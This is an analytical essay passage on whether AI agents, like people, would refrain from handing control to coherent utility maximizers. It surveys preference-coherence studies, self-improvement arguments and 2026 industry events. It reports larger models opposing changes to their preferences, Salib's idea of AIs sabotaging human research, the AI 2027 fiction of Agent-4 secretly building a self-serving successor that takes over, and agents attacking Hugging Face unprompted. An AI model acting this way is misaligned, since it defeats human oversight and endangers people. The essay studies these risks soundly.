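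To these choices they fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model chooses outcome x over outcome y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than d. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose x over y 84 per cent of the time, y over z 84 per cent of the time, and x over z 98 per cent of the time. If the model actually chose z over x more often than not, no set of averages and variances could match all three results. The accuracy of the fitted function's predictions is therefore a measure of how consistent the preferences are.

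The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly selected groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from a model that chose at random. More capable models also followed expected utility theory more closely, since the utility they gave a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed. This resembles the last step of Omohundro's argument, in which a system protects its utility function. However, Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist such changes.

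These results are the best evidence that coherence rises with capability, but one of them points the other way. The models also chose between 1,000 dollars now and various sums up to 60 months later. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, and among the models in general this pattern fitted better as they became larger. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a future sum is

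amount ÷ (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.1 per month, 1,300 dollars in six months is worth 1,300 ÷ 1.6 = 812 dollars now, so the agent prefers 1,000 dollars today. Now suppose both payments are two years further away. The smaller one is worth 1,000 ÷ 3.4 = 294 dollars and the larger one 1,300 ÷ 4 = 325, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. If it still discounts in the same way two years later, it will change its mind when the smaller payment becomes available.

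People, including some of the Philippine savers, show the same pattern. An agent that acts on such preferences may pay to make a plan and pay again to abandon it. The models' answers show that a model can become more consistent about outcomes while becoming less consistent about time, but the questions were hypothetical, and the models might not reverse a real decision.

### Do the fitted preferences hold up?

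Several papers from 2026 have tested whether these fitted functions describe anything stable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A+ to A and A to B, but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

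Ajayi and colleagues took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking that the order was clear, they kept 100 of these "ladders" and had each model choose between every version and each of 30 other statements. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement tested the model's consistency, for a total of 3,000 tests per model. A model passed a test if it chose each version at least as often as any worse version.

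| OpenAI model | Share passed without reasoning | Share passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made all three models more consistent, but the largest did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning. A model fails a whole ladder if its preference drops from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step, so the scores exaggerate how often the preferences go badly wrong. This strictness does not by itself explain why the largest model came second.

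Reasoning seems to make preferences more consistent in this study, in which Ajayi and colleagues compared models that could reason with models that could not. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less consistent when a model reasoned for longer than usual on its own. The findings are compatible, because Hägele and colleagues also found that a larger allowance for reasoning usually made errors slightly more consistent.

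A single ranking can still predict most of a model's choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including animals and government policy. These correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, one of the models that often failed the ladder test. Many of those choices may have been between outcomes with very different utilities, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are much closer. The paper also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model's stable ranking on a questionnaire may not motivate its actions.

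The remaining inconsistencies may come from a mixture of rankings rather than random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than a single utility function did. Such a mixture can produce cycles just as a vote can. If a model followed each of the three directors' rankings of sites a third of the time, its usual choices would form the same cycle as the board's votes. Each ranking would be coherent, but asking the model more times would only make the cycle clearer.

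A model's preferences can also depend on the job it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently in different deployment contexts. It then fitted utilities separately in each context for other outcomes, including human lives, money and the model's own shutdown, and those rankings also differed between contexts. A utility function fitted in one context may therefore poorly predict what the same model will choose in another.

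Whether an agent counts as coherent also depends on how much noise the test allows. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for whether a model follows a single ranking of seven moral principles. The weaker standard requires its choices between each pair of principles to agree with the ranking at least 50 per cent of the time, and the stricter one at least 90 per cent. A model that agreed with the ranking 70 per cent of the time on every pair would be coherent only by the weaker standard.

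### Which kind of coherence does the comparison need?

The comparison with people depends mainly on how consistent an agent's preferences are, because inconsistent preferences can give it a reason to put a maximizer in charge, while unsteady answers usually don't. A darts player who keeps missing the bullseye already has a clear goal and needs practice. A model with high error-incoherence might likewise do better by checking its work or averaging several attempts than by building a successor with different goals.

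The studies of fitted utilities are therefore more relevant to the comparison than the survey or the study of errors. They are also the most similar to the studies of human choice, but their questions are hypothetical, whereas the Dutch participants and the supermarket shoppers had real money at stake. A language model gains and loses nothing by preferring one imaginary outcome to another, so its inconsistencies don't yet show that it ends up worse off by its own standards.

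Persistence on long tasks also matters because an agent that forgets its aim halfway through a project will not manage to rebuild itself or design a successor. AI companies are training models to complete longer tasks, and one commenter on the critique of Hägele and colleagues found it absurd to suggest that models are becoming less coherent while the industry measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. But success at a long task shows mainly that a model can hold on to a goal it has been given, just as a person can spend four years completing a doctorate and still have circular preferences about what to do next.

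The evidence does not support a general rule that more intelligent agents are either more or less coherent. The comparison between people and AI agents therefore still holds, but it would be much less relevant if the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported continued and extended to real decisions. Training could then produce agents that behave almost like maximizers without any incoherent agent choosing to become one, and human restraint about handing over control would not help predict whether that happens.

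## Where do AI agents differ from people and institutions?

The comparison assumes that AI agents will share whatever has kept people and institutions from handing control to utility maximizers. Writers on AI have proposed at least six differences that might undermine this assumption. The table lists each difference and the explanation of human restraint that would not apply to AI agents if the difference were real.

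| Proposed difference | Does it hold for today's neural networks? | Explanation it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can read and rewrite itself | No, this is a forecast | Capability |
| It can copy itself and test variants | Yes, but developers control the process | Capability |
| It thinks faster | Yes | Capability, in part |
| It can verify another agent's commitments | Hardly, except perhaps between copies | Disagreement |
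| Its training rewards finishing long tasks | Yes | None directly, but training might make it coherent without a successor |
| It lacks evolved attachments | Unknown | Preference |

### Reading and rewriting oneself

Omohundro's argument begins with a system that understands its own software well enough to improve it. This is difficult for a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the network performs well. Nobody writes these numbers, and no single one represents a goal. A model could have a copy of its own weights and still not understand them well enough to improve itself, just as a neurologist with a perfect scan of her own brain might not know how to improve it.

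Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that today's AIs, like people, cannot remake themselves. But in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they predict that AIs will gain this ability. An AI might learn to edit its weights, or design a new AI that is easier to understand. They think AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

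*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues that we should not expect an AI to change itself in ways people would like, because it will use its current preferences to decide what counts as a flaw. If it keeps making bad predictions about experiments, it has a reason to fix that whatever its goals are. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it has a reason to keep wanting them, because that makes them more likely to get baked. The paper compares this to people's attitude to evolution. People know that natural selection favoured spreading their genes, but they would still rather raise a few children than spend their lives at sperm or egg donor clinics.

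This account convincingly explains which direction the changes would take, but not when AIs will be able to make them. An AI with access to its weights and some training software could already retrain itself without understanding the result, much as a person can take a drug with unpredictable effects. Making reliable changes requires more understanding. That understanding would matter to the comparison with people mainly because it would help an agent know its own goals, which it must do before it can put them in a utility function.

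### Copying and testing variants

A person cannot create a more coherent copy of herself and watch it for a year to see whether it lives better. Developers can copy a model exactly, change one copy and compare the two. An AI could do this itself if it had access to its own weights and enough computing power. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that people overlook such advantages because they think only about how clever each AI will be, though its author was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly described the future.

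Testing would help an agent that fears its successor's utility function leaves something out. If the successor makes a serious mistake in one decision out of a thousand, the probability that n independent tests all miss the problem is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 per cent for 1,000 tests and 5 per cent for 3,000. But a successor might behave differently after the tests, once nobody can overrule it, and a capable one might recognize that it is being tested.

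Even exact copies of an AI may have conflicting interests. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself. Its copy would want to bend the same metal, so the two would compete. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions. He adds that a large group of copies, like a company or a government, might do things that none of its members intended.

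### Thinking faster

Language models read and write much faster than people, which makes it faster to work out a utility function by asking questions. Rating every combination of 20 features would take a person about two years, but an AI rating 1,000 combinations a second would finish in about 17 minutes. With 40 features, the AI would need 35 years. Speed also doesn't help if the answers depend on how the questions are worded.

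An AI might try only to make itself faster, by improving its hardware and leaving its goals untouched. Salib considers this form of self-improvement fairly safe for the AI, but not perfectly safe. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find the rest of the world extremely slow, and might come to want different things as a result.

### Checking another agent's promises

Two states may fail to create a shared maximizer because neither trusts the other to keep obeying it. Salib suggests that AIs could avoid this problem by showing each other their code, or that an AI could predict the plans of an exact copy by examining its own. If either method worked, AIs could make agreements that states cannot.

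Salib concedes that an AI would have to understand the code it was shown. With neural networks, this is as hard as understanding its own weights, and the AI would also need proof that the other AI was running the weights it had revealed. Copies of one model have an advantage because they tend to respond alike, but they can diverge once they have different instructions and experiences. Even a single model may answer the same question differently on different attempts.

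### Do long tasks make a mind coherent?

A LessWrong user called 1a3orn doubts that making AIs more capable will also make them coherent, meaning free of conflicting drives. People who want to become more capable earn money, make powerful friends and study useful subjects, while those who want to resolve their inner conflicts take long walks, try hallucinogenic mushrooms or experiment with different ways of living. The two sets of activities have little in common, and some seem to work against each other. 1a3orn adds that children and language models both acquire a tangle of habits long before they can reflect on it, which makes the tangle hard to undo.

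Another user, Thane Ruthenis, replied that long tasks require coherence in any kind of mind. A project that takes years and involves several fields will fail unless whatever carries it out keeps aiming at the same result, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can do this. Ruthenis also suggested that the parts of a mind with long-term goals will tend to gain control over the short-sighted parts and negotiate with one another. A third participant described doing something similar when he started leaving his phone outside the bedroom, because he knew he would otherwise browse Twitter in bed at midnight.

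1a3orn largely accepted the point about tasks, but distinguished between a process staying coherent while it achieves something and a mind becoming more coherent by taking part in that process. The process might include a model, its instructions and its tools. 1a3orn thought that data and the environment usually shape a mind more than its own long-term goals do, and that training might reward short-sighted habits. In 1a3orn's view, current models try to complete each instruction and show little interest in getting more tasks. A participant who had tested OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, saying that following instructions could not fully explain o3's behaviour.

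Being able to finish a long task is different from having consistent preferences, since a person can finish a doctorate and still have circular preferences. But developers can discard a model that strays from its task and keep one that doesn't, which is much stronger selection than most people face. The distinction would also matter less if the tasks became broad enough. An AI that had to run a whole company for ten years would need to settle many conflicts between goals to do its job.

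### Would an AI be attached to its own drives?

Experiments suggest that people value making their own decisions, but an AI might not. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI with an impulse towards curiosity. Once the AI can calculate how much a piece of information is worth, it may remove the impulse as a crude substitute for that calculation, unless it values curiosity for its own sake, as people do. An AI that saw all its drives as crude substitutes would have little reason not to hand control to a maximizer that served the same purposes better.

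This is the most speculative of the six differences. Language models learn from human writing and may acquire some human attachments from it. Yudkowsky and Soares also emphasize that it is hard to predict what an AI will value. They note that people can grow fond of things they first did only as a means to an end, such as a familiar drive to the supermarket. They expect AIs to be strange in their own ways, and one of these could be an attachment to things they first did for another purpose.

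*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that people and other intelligent agents have values that depend on context, rather than a fixed goal they always pursue. In the comments, its author asked whether anyone would take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximizer. One reader answered that an agent might refuse the pill but still build a separate maximizer. The author doubted that anyone knew how to build a capable one on purpose. The reader proposed a loop in which a mind suggests plans, a fixed procedure evaluates them, and the system carries out the best one. The reader thought this would be inefficient at first and a very bad idea for most goals, but not impossible. So an agent that likes its own drives has a reason not to become a maximizer, but it may still build one unless it also wants to keep making its own decisions.

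### Could an AI trust an improved AI?

Salib argues that even an AI able to improve itself would usually have good reason not to, because it would face the same alignment problem as people. The alignment problem is how to ensure that a more capable system pursues its maker's goals. (When he writes about what an AI fears or wants, he means only that it acts as if it did.)

An AI could give its successor the same objective function, the formula that scores a system during training. This seems to be an advantage, but a system trained on that function may learn a different goal. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value the keys at least as much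 as the chests.

Suppose that training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure and a competitor for metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its goal in its weights and transfer it to the successor, which nobody yet knows how to do.

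The difficulty is slightly different if the successor is an explicit maximizer. The first AI can read and check the successor's utility function, but it still has to decide what that function should be, and copying its own training formula would give the wrong one.

According to Salib, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system with its goals.

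| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, in Salib's view |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself, stops when it sees the risk, and resumes once it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align an improved system | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
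| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

The fourth rating is hard to justify. In each of the last three orders, the AI can already align a successor by the time it can build one, so it never has a reason to hold back.

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should appear first. Most people can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024 he noted that GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at AI research. Models have since improved at research while alignment remains unsolved, which fits his order. He predicted that progress would level off when AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if they could influence it. If alignment is easier than he expects, he thinks people would probably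 solve it soon too.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an agent that sees a risk will avoid it. A model can explain reasoning it has read without acting on it. Salib himself points out that many people also understand the danger and keep building more capable AI.

### A maximizer that refuses to build a stronger one

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagined an economy in which agents can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants only paperclips starts with no power but can invest in more. It chooses its strength, y, to maximize

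(resources of everyone weaker than y) − (cost of reaching strength y).

Suppose an AI that maximizes paperclips must use up 0.6 per cent of the world's resources to become strong enough to take each further 1 per cent. It will keep going until it has taken everything, and will have 40 per cent left for paperclips.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by building specialist AIs, and that it can gain power only by building one that specializes in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than its maker and take its maker's resources too. The paperclip AI can make some paperclips without the specialist and none with it, so it never builds one. It will still build AIs that specialize in research, because they have no power to take anything from it.

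The paperclip AI could try to build a specialist whose goal is to give it resources. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had gathered enough power or finished its job, so it would keep using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. He concedes that his conclusion fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, and Salib also considers the two assumptions debatable.

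The AI in this model is already a maximizer, so its refusal has nothing to do with incoherence or a love of making decisions. Under the model's explanation, which could apply to both AIs and people, an agent may refuse to build something stronger than itself simply because it could not control the result.

### One careless builder

Even if most AIs held back from building a more capable successor carelessly, one exception might be enough. Suppose 100 AIs could each build such a successor, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so carelessly. If their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The AI that goes ahead will tend to be one that does not care about its successor's goals or has overestimated how well it has aligned them.

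Careless builders may not be rare. If someone asks one of today's AI agents to speed up a piece of software, the agent will very probably do it and is unlikely to check whether the software will help train a future competitor.

Salib believes AIs could hold back together. The first few to become capable of self-improvement would be a small group, and they might be able to read each other's plans. He also suggests that the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if everyone else cooperates. For example, suppose two AIs face these payoffs:

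| | The other AI holds back | The other AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| Improve | 6 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the other AI holds back, holding back is worth 8p and improving is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 60 per cent. Reading the other AI's plans could provide that confidence. But if there are five other AIs, and the agreement fails for everyone when any one of them improves, then even if each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, the probability that all five do is only 59 per cent, which makes holding back slightly worse than improving.

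People could also break the agreement by continuing to build more capable AIs. Salib suggests that the AIs might stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. This would not be reassuring, because AIs that could secretly block all human research on AI would already have taken an important decision away from people.

### How Agent-4 builds Agent-5

In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo published with several co-authors in April 2025, an AI recognizes this alignment problem and solves it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the team suggests treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", since most of the team expected slower progress. It is fiction and can't show how likely these events are, but it describes in unusual detail how an incoherent agent might build a coherent successor.

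*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that has an AI called Agent-4 design its replacement, Agent-5. Like people, Agent-4 has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and does not know which of its preferences are its real goals. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's rules, but Agent-4 secretly intends it to serve Agent-4. Agent-4 can run 300,000 copies of itself at 60 times human speed, so each copy can do five years' work in a month. By November 2027, it understands its own workings well enough to build Agent-5.

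Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, rather than trying to write down everything it values. The purpose is to let Agent-4 keep growing and flourishing in whatever ways it wants. In practice, the goal means gathering power and eliminating threats.

Agent-4 is like a rich woman who tells her trustees to protect her and her money until she decides how to spend it. The trustees can do this without knowing whether she will choose art or medicine. Agent-4 likewise gains a powerful protector now and can work out its values later, so it seems to get much of the benefit of waiting without having to delay building the maximizer.

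But the goal still has to define what it means for Agent-4 to be safe. An unchanging Agent-4 might be the easiest to protect, so Agent-5 could preserve it and stop it from growing. Telling Agent-5 to let Agent-4 grow as it wishes does not fully solve this, because Agent-5 then has to work out what Agent-4 wishes. Agent-5 is also much more intelligent, so it could persuade Agent-4 to want whatever is easiest to provide.

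It is also unclear which Agent-4 to protect. In the scenario, individual copies do not mind being shut down, and only the collective tries to preserve itself. If groups of copies developed different goals, Agent-5 would have to choose between them. Agent-5 might also never consider Agent-4 safe enough, and keep putting resources into defence when Agent-4 wanted them for research. Gans raised the same problem about a specialist told to serve its maker. Agent-4 could not correct any of these mistakes if Agent-5 refused to let it.

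None of this goes wrong in the scenario. Agent-5 makes a deal with a Chinese AI, and both countries gradually replace their AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. Replacing them gradually reduces the need for trust, because a country that breaks the agreement when the process is 30 per cent complete has to fight both the other country and the 30 per cent of its own systems that already run the new AI. The governments believe Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. It eventually kills nearly everyone and rebuilds the Earth to suit Agent-4.

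The shared successor works only if both AIs can verify its goals, and the claim that they can is another forecast. Agent-4 has less reason to wait than most people do, because OpenBrain could retrain or replace it. A person whose employer planned to change her values next month might also accept a protector she did not fully trust.

### Are companies already superhuman agents?

If companies are already superhuman agents, their behaviour might be a better guide to advanced AI than a hypothetical scenario. Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are artificial agents that already share the world with people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case for organizations together with their computers. Economists often model organizations as having preferences, and organizations have a lot of power to pursue them.

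AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between systems that think faster than people, systems that combine many minds, and systems that think better. Corporations come closest to the second type, but Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful than existing human groups.

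Yudkowsky is more sceptical in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. His test is whether a system is efficient, meaning roughly that people cannot predict its mistakes or find better ways to achieve its goals. He argues that companies generally fail in both respects. Share prices often fall after a company does something stupid, so investors can recognize the company's mistakes. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine what many people know into one good forecast, but nobody knows a similar way to combine their strategic skill.

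If 1,000 people estimate a weight and their errors are independent, the error of their average will typically be about 32 times smaller than one person's. Chess moves can't be averaged this way. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. It was a hard game, so the group did play well, but not thousands of times better than its members.

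Yudkowsky's argument shows that companies are poor models of a superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to comparing companies with AI agents, because that comparison requires only that companies are capable, have conflicting goals and could put a suitable maximizer in charge. An AI could also be powerful or dangerous long before it was efficient at everything.

A company staffed by AIs might behave differently from a company today because it could copy its best manager into every department, and developers could retrain a department whose goals conflicted with the rest. Today's companies cannot copy their employees or change their goals so directly. They are therefore better evidence about AI systems whose parts are hard to copy or change than about systems whose parts are easy to copy or change.

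## Are people now building successors that could take over their decisions?

In 2022, when LessWrong readers compared people with AI agents, nobody had built a machine that could plausibly take over an institution's decisions. By late 2026, AI companies were using their models to do much of the work of building the next ones. People still had not put an explicit maximizer in charge, but it was less obvious that they would never build any successor.

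### How much research do AI companies delegate?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It includes time that agents spend on bad ideas.

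OpenAI also announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. The current system needs a lot of human help. Over six months, among tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half required people to step in at least once.

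Each new version of Anthropic's Claude also speeds up work on the next one, and Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to a filing for investors cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text that its coding agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who decides, because a decision to stop a project can take only a few words, while the project's code can run to thousands of lines.

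The growth of delegation fits the capability explanation. Researchers handed over more tasks as agents became able to do them, and few seem to have insisted on writing the code themselves. We don't yet know whether they would hand over the choice of what to research, because no agent has been shown to make that choice better than they do.

### Are these systems successors or maximizers?

A coding agent is a tool as long as a researcher can reject its code. A system would be a successor to the researchers if it chose the experiments, judged the results and decided what to train next, and they could no longer overrule it. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own replacement without human guidance. Today's agents are well short of this, but some cases fall between tool and successor. For example, a researcher who approves thousands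 of lines of code that she has no time to read has little control over the code, even though she is still allowed to reject it.

None of these systems is an explicit maximizer, because they are neural networks with no written utility function. Developers train them with a numerical score, but a system may learn a different goal, as the AI that hoarded keys did. Developers also write guidelines for how a model should behave, and these do not assign a number to every outcome. So even if Claude ran all of Anthropic's research one day, that would not show that people want a maximizer in charge.

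If AI companies built a successor that could take over their decisions, they would show that an institution can do this without first working out its own goals. Omohundro expected a system to write down its goals first, and the fictional Agent-4 had to understand its own workings before it could build Agent-5. AI companies have done neither. If they continue this way, people may hand over a great deal of control without ever producing the coherent maximizer that the original argument predicts.

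### Do the builders want to give up control?

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people are building successors that could take over their decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

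Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his reply, in which he distinguishes governing a society from doing a particular task. For thousands of years, he wrote, people have defended autocracy on the grounds that it makes better or faster decisions. He thinks societies should not give up self-government even if that were true, and he applies the same argument to government by AI. He has mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing a drug. He worries about job losses and about AI systems that build their successors with too little supervision, and he adds that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better.

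His argument about government is a pure case of the preference explanation, because no record of good decisions would change his mind. On tasks, he is closer to the capability explanation. Mills reports that he told an interviewer in February that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake. However, tasks and government are hard to separate, because a task such as deciding which patients get a hospital bed becomes part of governing when it is done for a whole country.

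Other executives said similar things. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". But these statements are easy to make, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week before Amodei's reply. Mills reports that some AI leaders feared that talk of handing over decisions was adding to a political backlash. Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his.

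### What the public and the advocates of succession want

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Yet nearly three quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, and about six in ten wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. Respondents seem to welcome AI as a tool, provided they can decide when to use it. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that recent polls still show substantial public concern.

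In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The 64 per cent includes both people who are waiting for better technology, as the capability explanation predicts, and people who would refuse it in any case. Opinion also depends on what people compare AI with. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, which may reflect their opinion of politicians more than a wish to obey a machine.

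A few people openly welcome successors. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should prepare for AI succession and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Humanity has no single government or agreed view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
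3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI systems or to people enhanced by technology, and suggested that people could think of these systems as their offspring.

Sutton's first step uses the same fact as the disagreement explanation to support the opposite conclusion. Disagreement can stop a group from building a shared maximizer, but it can also stop the group from enforcing a shared ban, which leaves any member free to build a successor. The fourth step is the weakest, because the most intelligent people do not generally run companies or countries, and an intelligent system could remain under its owners' control for a long time. Sutton's enthusiasm also shows that not everyone prefers human control, so the preference explanation can apply to most people at best.

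### AI systems in formal office

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would take over decisions about tenders step by step. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he could take back any authority the appointment gave Diella. Even if Diella eventually chose the winner of every tender, its authority would cover only one narrow field.

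In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL would join its board. VITAL was legally only an observer, but the partners agreed to make only investments that its analysis supported. This gave it something like a veto, which the partners could revoke whenever they wanted.

Voters have had few chances to choose an AI. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make his decisions. He won about 3 per cent of the vote. Voters may have preferred a human mayor, or doubted with good reason that a 2024 chatbot could run a city, or both.

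### Calls to slow down

If the builders want to keep control, they should be willing to slow down when they are in danger of losing it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

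In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi compares a signature count from the same evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. Nate Soares thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of disaster, they would close it immediately.

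In September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. However, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

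### What the pauses changed

OpenAI had already paused some training. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. On 7 August it found signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and restricted work on it further. In the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by another 59.2 per cent, but a 17.2 per cent rise for other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

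OpenAI had slowed one model down, but most of the computing power this freed moved to other work. These percentages imply that the total used for the reinforcement learning OpenAI analysed fell by about 2 per cent. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units of computing power, they lost 59.2 units, and the other models gained 85 per cent of that, or about 50. Since 50 units was a 17.2 per cent increase, the other models must already have been using about 293. The total therefore fell from 393 to about 384.

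OpenAI later restarted some of the work it had stopped, under stronger controls, and kept other work on hold. In September it promised to slow down or stop developing any system that it could not adequately safeguard.

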